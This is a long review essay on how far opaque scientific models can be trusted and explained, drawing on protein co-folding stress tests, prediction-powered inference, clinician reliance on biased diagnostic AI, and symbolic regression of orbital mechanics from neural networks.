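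Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues help to hold it in its pocket. The researchers changed the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP in three ways:

- *Removal.* They replaced every one with glycine, which has almost no side chain.
- *Packing.* They replaced every one with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket.
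- *Inversion.* They replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. After removal, all four models kept ATP in essentially the same position. After packing, some shifted it, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket. After inversion, the models again left ATP in the original site. Several predictions for packed and inverted sites had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

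CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, bound to an inhibitor. None of the models had trained on this complex. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein, but the other three models kept the inhibitor in nearly its original position after every change.

A co-folding model always puts the ligand somewhere, so only a low confidence score can indicate that the ligand doesn't bind. Masters and colleagues tested this by altering the binding sites of 285 complexes and giving them to AlphaFold3. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the model put the ligand within 2 Å of its original position in 78 percent of the unaltered complexes and in 42 to 52 percent of the altered ones. The altered complexes are like the 30 unusual cases in the worked example, in that a score can be well calibrated on ordinary proteins but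 badly wrong on them. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites a similar result, in which mutations that reversed the charge of a binding site neither moved the predicted ATP nor substantially lowered the confidence.

Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so Masters and colleagues compared the predictions with simulations based on the forces between atoms. In the simulations, ATP was in CDK2's pocket 61 percent of the time before any change and never after packing or inversion. After removal, it was still there 42 percent of the time, because it can also bind to the main chain. The models' predictions in the removal test may therefore not have been far wrong, and the case against them rests on the packing and inversion tests.

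The simulations also complicate a test in which the researchers added methyl groups to the ligand, glucose, one at a time. This makes the sugar bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in place. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, ordinary glucose stayed bound 91 percent of the time, and the sugar with one methyl group still stayed bound 81 percent of the time. The figure fell to 6 percent only after the second was added. AlphaFold3 moved the sugar out gradually, and Boltz-1's predictions changed most slowly.

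Masters and colleagues suggest that these failures may come from the models' input. Besides the protein's sequence, most of these models receive related sequences from other organisms, and often known structures of related proteins, which a search program finds. If somebody changes 11 residues out of several hundred, the search probably returns the same relatives, so much of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis about how the models use their input.

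### Newer tests on unfamiliar complexes

Altered binding sites are artificial, and a chemist might care more about how the models do on real drug candidates. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and the similar model Protenix on 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data had been gathered. They measured how closely each complex's pocket and the ligand's position in it resembled anything in the training data. All four models did much better on complexes that resembled their training data.

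Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional structures. This made more of the test complexes similar to its training data, but it didn't seem to improve predictions for the dissimilar ones. Adding physical rules to Boltz-1 got rid of most of the impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms, but accuracy still depended on similarity to the training data. A physically reasonable structure is therefore weak evidence that the ligand is in the right place.

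The best evidence on the other side comes from Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had determined, but not yet published, the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. On the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70 percent of the ligands within 2 Å. Boltz-2 placed 53 percent that accurately, and DOCK3.7, a conventional program that calculates physical interactions, placed 40 percent. AlphaFold3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to a ligand's similarity to those in its training data.

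The two studies may be compatible, because they measure similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of the ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in their pockets, and warn that chemically different ligands can sit in very similar ways. Up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs, so the models could have learned how ligands usually bind to Mac1 and applied this to new molecules. That is useful in a drug project, which often examines hundreds of ligands for one protein, but it is not evidence that the models would succeed on an unfamiliar pocket.

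Confidence scores were moderately helpful on Mac1. AlphaFold3's score for the ligand separated correct from incorrect positions with an AUROC of 0.76. The models did badly when the protein changed shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold3 did not predict the opening in any of them. It often put the ligand in the right place anyway, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it has learned typical patterns of interaction rather than deeper physics.

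### Correcting a statistic without opening the network

Scientists often don't need every prediction to be right. They may want an average over thousands of proteins, and for this there is a method that works with any network, however opaque. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a small number of real measurements. To estimate an average, they use

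θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

The first term is the average prediction f over N unmeasured cases. The second is the average error of the predictions on n cases with measured values Yᵢ. Subtracting this error removes the network's bias, whatever its cause.

Suppose a biologist wants to know what share of residues are in disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. A network classifies 10,000 random residues and labels 32 percent of them disordered. The biologist also has measurements for another 400 random residues. Among these, the network wrongly labels 30 ordered residues as disordered and misses 10 disordered ones. It therefore overestimates the share by (30 − 10)/400, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 32 − 5 = 27 percent.

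The 95 percent confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 · √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N)

where σ²₁ is the variance of the errors and σ²₂ is the variance of the predictions. In the example, σ²₁ is 0.0975 and σ²₂ is 0.2176, which gives 27 ± 3.2 percent. If 110 of the 400 measured residues are disordered, the measurements alone give 27.5 ± 4.4 percent. To get an interval as narrow as the combined one without the network, the biologist would have to measure about 750 residues. Treating the predictions as if they were measurements gives 32 ± 0.9 percent, which looks the most precise but ignores the bias.

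Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this with AlphaFold. Other researchers had used its predictions to ask whether the chemical changes that cells make to finished proteins occur more often in disordered regions. Treating the predictions as measurements greatly exaggerated the association. Showing that an association exists took 316 measured residues with the correction and 799 with measurements alone.

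The original method can give a wider interval than the measurements alone if the predictions are bad. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies every prediction by an adjustable weight λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the network, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. A suitable choice of λ guarantees a variance no higher than the measurements alone would give.

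In its basic form, the method requires that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same population and that the network did not train on the measured ones. If the biologist could measure only proteins that crystallise easily, the correction would be right for those but might be wrong for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift, but it still needs relevant measurements. The method also corrects only the average, so the biologist still doesn't know which of the 10,000 unmeasured residues the network mislabelled.

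### What an inside view could add

Researchers can check calibration and correct averages without understanding the network, and both methods work well where measurements of similar cases exist. Looking inside the network would be most useful where no such measurements exist, as with a new mutation in a binding site. Masters and colleagues tried to identify the complexes on which AlphaFold3 wrongly kept the ligand in place, using the protein's family, the number of similar examples in the training data, and properties of the pocket and ligand. None of these clearly separated those complexes from the others. A sign inside the network might work better. If the ligand's predicted position depended almost entirely on the related sequences and hardly at all on the atoms around it, a chemist would have reason to distrust the prediction even when the confidence score was high.

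The layers of AlphaFold that produce pLDDT estimate the accuracy of its predictions from the network's internal activity, which includes 384 numbers for each residue. Nobody had to understand those numbers to build the layers. The layers' success shows that a network's internal activity can help predict its errors even if nobody interprets it.

To show that understanding improves calibration, researchers would have to build a confidence score that uses an interpreted property of the network, such as its dependence on related sequences. They would then have to compare its ECE with that of the built-in score on complexes unlike the training data, including some with altered binding sites. A fair test would also include a third score, which adjusts the built-in one using the same measurements but no interpretation. None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Researchers have begun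 to list the features that protein models learn, and these might supply such a property.

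## Clinicians and biased models: do explanations correct misplaced trust?

Calibration is a property of the model, and even a perfectly calibrated confidence score does no good if the person reading it ignores it. Reliance is what a person does with the model's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice.

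Explanations are supposed to reduce both mistakes. If a doctor can see that a network based its diagnosis on the letter in the corner of an X-ray, she can disregard that diagnosis.

### Why accuracy and agreement can mislead

Many studies measure only whether people become more accurate with an explanation. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays and gets 90 right. A doctor who follows 80 percent of its answers, right and wrong alike, will on average get 74 right: 72 of those 90 and 2 of the other 10. If an explanation persuades her to follow 95 percent, her average will rise to 86, but she will be no better at spotting the network's mistakes. With a network that gets only 40 right, the same change would lower her average from 44 to 41.

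To test whether explanations correct misplaced trust, a study has to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all of its advice was correct, so anything that made people trust the advice more would have helped.

Counting how often people agree with wrong outputs can also exaggerate over-reliance, because they might have reached the same answer alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 cases. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, and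 in the other 12 it had changed from right to wrong.

### A model that judged patients by their age

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a bad model. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial registration, which appears in Veeva's *Human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*, the researchers hypothesized that biased models would make clinicians less accurate and that explanations would partly restore their accuracy.

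Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online. They read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

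The first two vignettes came without a model and gave a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an attribution heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

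| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | – |
| Normal model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Normal model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model, so the study doesn't show that they are useless. Clinicians with heatmaps still did much worse than they had without any model. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

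The heatmaps were similar to those that helped researchers discover that X-ray networks were using side markers. But those researchers were looking for faults, had many maps to compare, and could alter the images to test their suspicions. A clinician with one patient has to realise that the bright area shows what the model used, not where the disease is, and then conclude that the prediction deserves less weight. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Nobody tested whether a short lesson on this would have helped.

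The result is also little evidence about explanations that aren't heatmaps. A sentence such as "this score is high mainly because the patient is over 80" would have saved the clinicians from having to interpret highlighted bones. On the other hand, the study was an easy test for heatmaps, because a model with a less obvious bias might highlight the lungs and look sensible.

### Experiments in which heatmaps helped

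Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) got better results from heatmaps in two randomised experiments, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw a score from a neural network, and some also saw a heatmap.

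The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without a defect or lesion. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6 to 96.3 percent for the workers, a gain of 7.7 points (95 percent interval 3.3 to 12.0), and from 79.1 to 83.8 percent for the radiologists, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3).

The two groups improved in different ways. The gap in the last column below is the share of right outputs that people followed minus the share of wrong outputs they followed. It would be 0 for the doctor above, who follows right and wrong outputs equally often.

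| Group | Followed right outputs | Followed wrong outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Workers, with heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

The workers got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, while the radiologists mostly became more willing to follow the network, including when it was wrong. This helped overall because the network was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists followed its wrong outputs 49.2 percent of the time with heatmaps, up from 42.3 percent without them. That rise could easily be chance, since the network made only five mistakes, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped the radiologists catch errors.

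One likely reason for the difference is that a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist who looks at a faint shadow in a lung may still be unsure what it is. If so, heatmaps help most when they direct people to something they can check for themselves. But the factory network was also more accurate, and the tasks differed in other ways, so the experiments can't confirm this explanation.

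Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations added only 1.5 points, and suggest that its participants may have lost trust because they also saw a biased model. Both details match the JAMA study. A loss of trust might explain why heatmaps added so little to the normal model there, but those clinicians still trusted the biased model enough to lose 11 points.

Other results are also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A network's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, but that further increase was not statistically significant. The type of explanation may matter too. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues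 found in 2024 that radiologists were more accurate when explanations were based on features of the particular image than when they were based on typical examples. The radiologists were also more receptive to the AI's advice, so the gain in accuracy might come from the same increase in willingness to follow it.

### Explanations in words, and predictions withheld

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, so physicians don't have to interpret a heatmap. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained serious errors.

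Expertise seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice, but experts are still vulnerable to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

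If people can't reject wrong outputs, a system could hide the outputs that seem likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses. In place of a doubtful prediction, one group saw a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so their selection was more accurate than any working system's could be. They could hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11 percent of the predictions they hid were right.

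| Decisions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | AI shown | AI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but missed it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented unnecessary treatments but not missed treatments. The clinicians had acknowledged in advance that a withheld prediction didn't mean the patient was healthy, yet many may have taken it that way. They may also have focused on the conditions whose predictions they could still see.

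This matters for the idea, raised by the AlphaFold results, that a sign inside a network could warn people when its stated confidence is wrong. Even a nearly perfect warning helps only if users interpret it correctly. Practice might help. With AI, the share of treatments missed rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

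### Illusions of understanding

When a clinician follows a biased model, somebody can later count the wrong diagnoses. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools can lead scientists into a mistake that is harder to notice, which is believing they understand more about the world than they do.

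Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can know everything, so people rely on what others know. This works well, but people easily mistake others' understanding for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it works. Machines can have a similar effect. People overestimate their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, and students do so after answering test questions with AI.

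Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to be especially ready to trust AI, because it seems objective and seems to grasp things that are too complex for people. They describe three resulting illusions:

- *Explanatory depth.* A scientist whose model predicts something with 97 percent accuracy believes she understands why it happens.
- *Exploratory breadth.* Scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
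- *Objectivity.* Scientists believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

The first illusion is the most relevant to interpretability. Messeri and Crockett link it to the *prediction–explanation fallacy*, in which scientists treat an accurate predictive model as an account of what produced the data. They also count the lack of interpretability among the risks of predictive AI. A good explanation can dispel the illusion, as it did when Pampari and colleagues found the enzyme's signature in their DNA model.

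Explanations can also strengthen the illusion. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, reductive and quantitative, and note that such explanations can make people feel they understand something when they don't. An attribution map is all three, since it reduces a huge calculation to one number per pixel. It can also look convincing when it explains little, as the maps from Guided Backpropagation did. Attribution could encourage the second illusion too, because a scientist who relies on maps will mostly think of hypotheses about places in the image and may never consider a difference across the whole image, such as blur.

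The evidence that this happens to scientists is limited. Most of the experiments Messeri and Crockett cite tested ordinary people or students, and they leave the question of whether expertise protects against these illusions to future research. They also point to overoptimistic claims in papers that use machine learning, which they think probably come from a poor understanding of its limits. That is plausible, but careless testing and the pressure to publish could also lead to such claims.

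*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked whether published social science findings could be reproduced. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than those led by it, but no better than those without AI. This is a reason not to assume that AI helps experts find mistakes, but the trial compared ways of working rather than explanations, and its results don't show how well the researchers thought they understood the findings.

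Asking people whether AI is misleading them is not enough either. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. A better experiment would ask scientists, before and after they see an explanation, to rate their understanding of the network and predict how it will respond to altered inputs. If their ratings rise more than their predictions improve, the explanation has made them overestimate how well they understand the network. To find out whether they also overestimate their understanding of the phenomenon, researchers would have to ask them to predict the results of new experiments on the cells or tissue.

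## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the law of gravity

The third benefit claimed for interpretability is that scientists may be able to extract something new about the world from what a network has learned. Planetary orbits are a good test because we already know the laws that govern them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that apply to much more than planets. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses, or some other pattern that gives the right positions.

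*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to extract physical laws from neural networks. Scientists would train a network to predict how a physical system moves, then distil it by replacing all or part of it with an equation that reproduces its behaviour. Physicists can combine an equation with existing theories, which they can't do with a million weights.

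### Searching for a formula

The tool for this is symbolic regression. Ordinary regression starts from a formula such as y = ax + b and adjusts the numbers a and b to fit the data. Symbolic regression searches for the form of the formula as well. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how Cranmer's program PySR does this:

1. It starts with several separate populations of formulas.
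2. It picks a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compares them on accuracy and length.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy, for example by turning a plus into a times or by swapping a piece with another formula.
4. After many rounds, it simplifies the formulas, adjusts their constants and moves some of them to other populations.

The length of a formula is the number of variables, constants and operations in it. For example, (m₁ × m₂) ÷ (r × r) has a length of 7. Longer formulas can usually fit the data better, so PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length and gives each one a score:

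score = ln(error of the next shorter formula / error of this formula) / (difference in length)

The table shows some of the formulas PySR found for part of a network trained on simulated particles that attracted each other with a force proportional to 1/r². The distance between two particles is r, its horizontal and vertical components are Δx and Δy, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force. The table leaves out an overall factor and an added constant.

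| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Increasing the formula's length from 16 to 18 halves the error, but increasing it to 20 barely changes the error further, so PySR selects the formula of length 18. This formula has the right form, because Δx/r is a direction and dividing it by r² gives a force that falls with the square of the distance. But the scoring rule is only a convention, and another rule could select a different formula from the same list.

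### Splitting the network into parts

The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With ten symbols to choose from, there are 10¹⁸ strings of length 18, many of them meaningless. Gradient descent can't help, because it works by small adjustments, and a plus sign can't be changed gradually into a times sign.

Cranmer and his colleagues made the search smaller by using a graph network, which has two parts. The first part looks at a pair of bodies and produces a few numbers, called a message. The network adds up all the messages for a given body, and the second part turns the total into the body's acceleration:

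acceleration of body i = a(Σⱼ b(i, j))

Here b is the first part and a is the second. Physicists calculate a body's acceleration in much the same way, by adding up the forces from all the other bodies.

Suppose there are N candidates for formula a and N for formula b. Symbolic regression applied directly to the data has to find both formulas at once, so it must search N² combinations. With a trained network, one can record each part's inputs and outputs and search for the two formulas separately, which leaves only 2N candidates. If N is a million, that is two million candidates instead of a trillion. According to Tan and colleagues, symbolic regression on the raw data fails to recover the true forces.

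If messages and forces have the same number of components, they are closely related, though not necessarily equal. When a body has one neighbour, the function a must turn that neighbour's message into the force it exerts. When there are two neighbours, a must turn the sum of their messages into the sum of their forces. So a(e₁ + e₂) = a(e₁) + a(e₂), which means that the function a is linear and each component of a message must be a fixed linear combination of the force's components. This explains the 0.59 in the table.

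Tan and colleagues used their software, SymTorch, to repeat experiments from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). They simulated four particles moving in a plane under each of four force laws (springs, electric charges, 1/r and 1/r²) and examined two message components for each law. When the messages had only two components, PySR recovered the right form for all eight components examined. When the messages had 100 components and nothing encouraged the network to use fewer, PySR recovered the right form for only four of the eight. But for three of the four laws, the networks with 100 components predicted accelerations about as accurately as those with two. Accurate predictions are therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can read a law out of a network.

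Another of their experiments shows how much it helps to build physics into a network. They trained two identical networks on ten temperatures from a simulation of heat spreading along a line, and penalised one for violating the known heat equation, the conditions at the ends of the line and the initial conditions. PySR recovered the exact solution from that network, with constants correct to two decimal places, but failed on the other network.

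### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried Cranmer's method on the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS system, at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

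The network didn't have to discover all of mechanics, because the researchers had built in a good deal of it:

- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass, which is Newton's second law.
- Two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, which is his third law.
- Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up.
- Only the bodies' positions relative to each other matter. The researchers also rotated the whole system at random during training, so that no direction in space would be special.

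They also expressed distances as logarithms, which made their huge range easier to learn, and let PySR use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They did not supply the masses, the gravitational constant or the way the force depends on mass and distance. Each body had a number in place of its mass. The Sun's was fixed at 1, and training set the others together with the network's weights.

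After training, the network predicted accelerations to within about 0.2 percent, although the paths calculated from them drifted away from the true ones after several months. PySR then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the part of the network that computes forces. The one with the highest score was

F = −G m₁m₂ **r**/r³

which is Newton's law, with a value of G close to the true one. Here **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length.

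The masses fitted with the network were off by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 percent. The remaining errors were mostly in bodies that hardly affect the others, such as small moons. This makes sense because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass shows only in its pull on other bodies. With the new masses, the formula predicted the three test years as well as Newton's law with the correct masses did, and much better than the network it came from.

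Impressively, distillation improved the predictions. The true law is short, so preferring short formulas removed the network's errors. However, the data are a little less independent of the law than they seem. HORIZONS supplies positions that astronomers calculate by fitting a model of gravity to observations, so the data already reflected the law more cleanly than raw telescope observations would. Lemos and colleagues also knew the law in advance, which helps in deciding what to build in and when to stop. They say that they could not have recovered the law without the built-in physics, and that scientists should treat the formulas as candidates for further experiments.

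### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network learns about orbits without such help. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 109 million weights. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position from a sequence of earlier ones. The training data included no forces or masses.

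On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers looked at its *inductive bias*, the kind of pattern a learning method tends to learn when the data fit more than one. Someone who thinks in terms of forces should need only a few examples of a new quantity to work out its other values. So the researchers trained the transformer a little further on a few such examples and looked at what it predicted for the remaining cases.

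In the first test, the researchers made up 100 new quantities, each a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer relied on these properties, it should make similar predictions for planets with similar properties. Instead, it often made different predictions for very similar situations and similar predictions for very different ones.

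In the second test, they gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five random samples of other systems. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The formulas they got were:

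| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar cases in its data. Symbolic regression on these estimates gave Newton's law for all five samples, so symbolic regression could find the law when the estimates reflected it.

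The five formulas look like what symbolic regression produces when it has to fit predictions that follow no simple law, so they don't show that the transformer contains five laws of gravity. Three of them don't include distance, and cos(cos(z)) lies between 0.54 and 1 for any z.

The control knew the masses, but this advantage doesn't seem to fully explain why the transformer did worse. The transformer couldn't work out all the masses, because a planet's own mass cancels out of its motion and the simulated planets didn't pull on each other. But for our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and the transformer still did badly. In the larger test, they gave it two true forces from every orbit on which they tested it. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, so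 that both bodies moved noticeably, and the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

The researchers also tried three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included plenty of physics. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, with no hint that these values were forces, and asked it to fill in the other 440. The results were mostly poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

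*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates off the numbers that represent the bins, they found only a rough map, in which a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate measure of how far apart two points are, a network will have trouble with a force that depends on distance.

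They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. They report that this transformer fitted ellipses to the planet's past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they let it see only the most recent positions, it represented forces instead. The reason is that in Newton's mechanics, over a short time step Δt,

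next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network that can't see the rest of the orbit has no ellipse to fit, so it has to estimate the acceleration. Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's law, but here, too, the researchers had to supply an assumption about physics, namely that the distant past doesn't matter. It is a much weaker assumption than those in the solar system study.

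### From the model to nature

Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of transformer that can both predict orbits, but in different ways. The quality of the predictions need not reveal which way matches how nature works. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about nature from a network.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this into a general argument. They picture a chain:

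phenomenon ← model ← explanation

A faithful explanation of a reliable model may not tell us how the phenomenon works. A model is reliable if its outputs agree with the phenomenon, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model computes. We can establish both without knowing whether the model gets its outputs in the same way that nature produces the outcomes.

Oh and Jin argue that better models and better explanations wouldn't help. Suppose two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. A scientist with a faithful explanation of that model would believe something true about nature, while a scientist with a faithful explanation of the other would believe something false. Their evidence is equally good, so the first scientist is right only by luck.

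In SymTorch's particle simulations, the formulas distilled for the 1/r and 1/r² forces included the mass of the particle exerting the force but not the mass of the particle feeling it. The first part of the network may have learned accelerations instead of forces, in which case the second part wouldn't need to divide by mass. The predictions would be the same either way, but a physicist who read the formula as the force would wrongly conclude that the force on a particle doesn't depend on its own mass.

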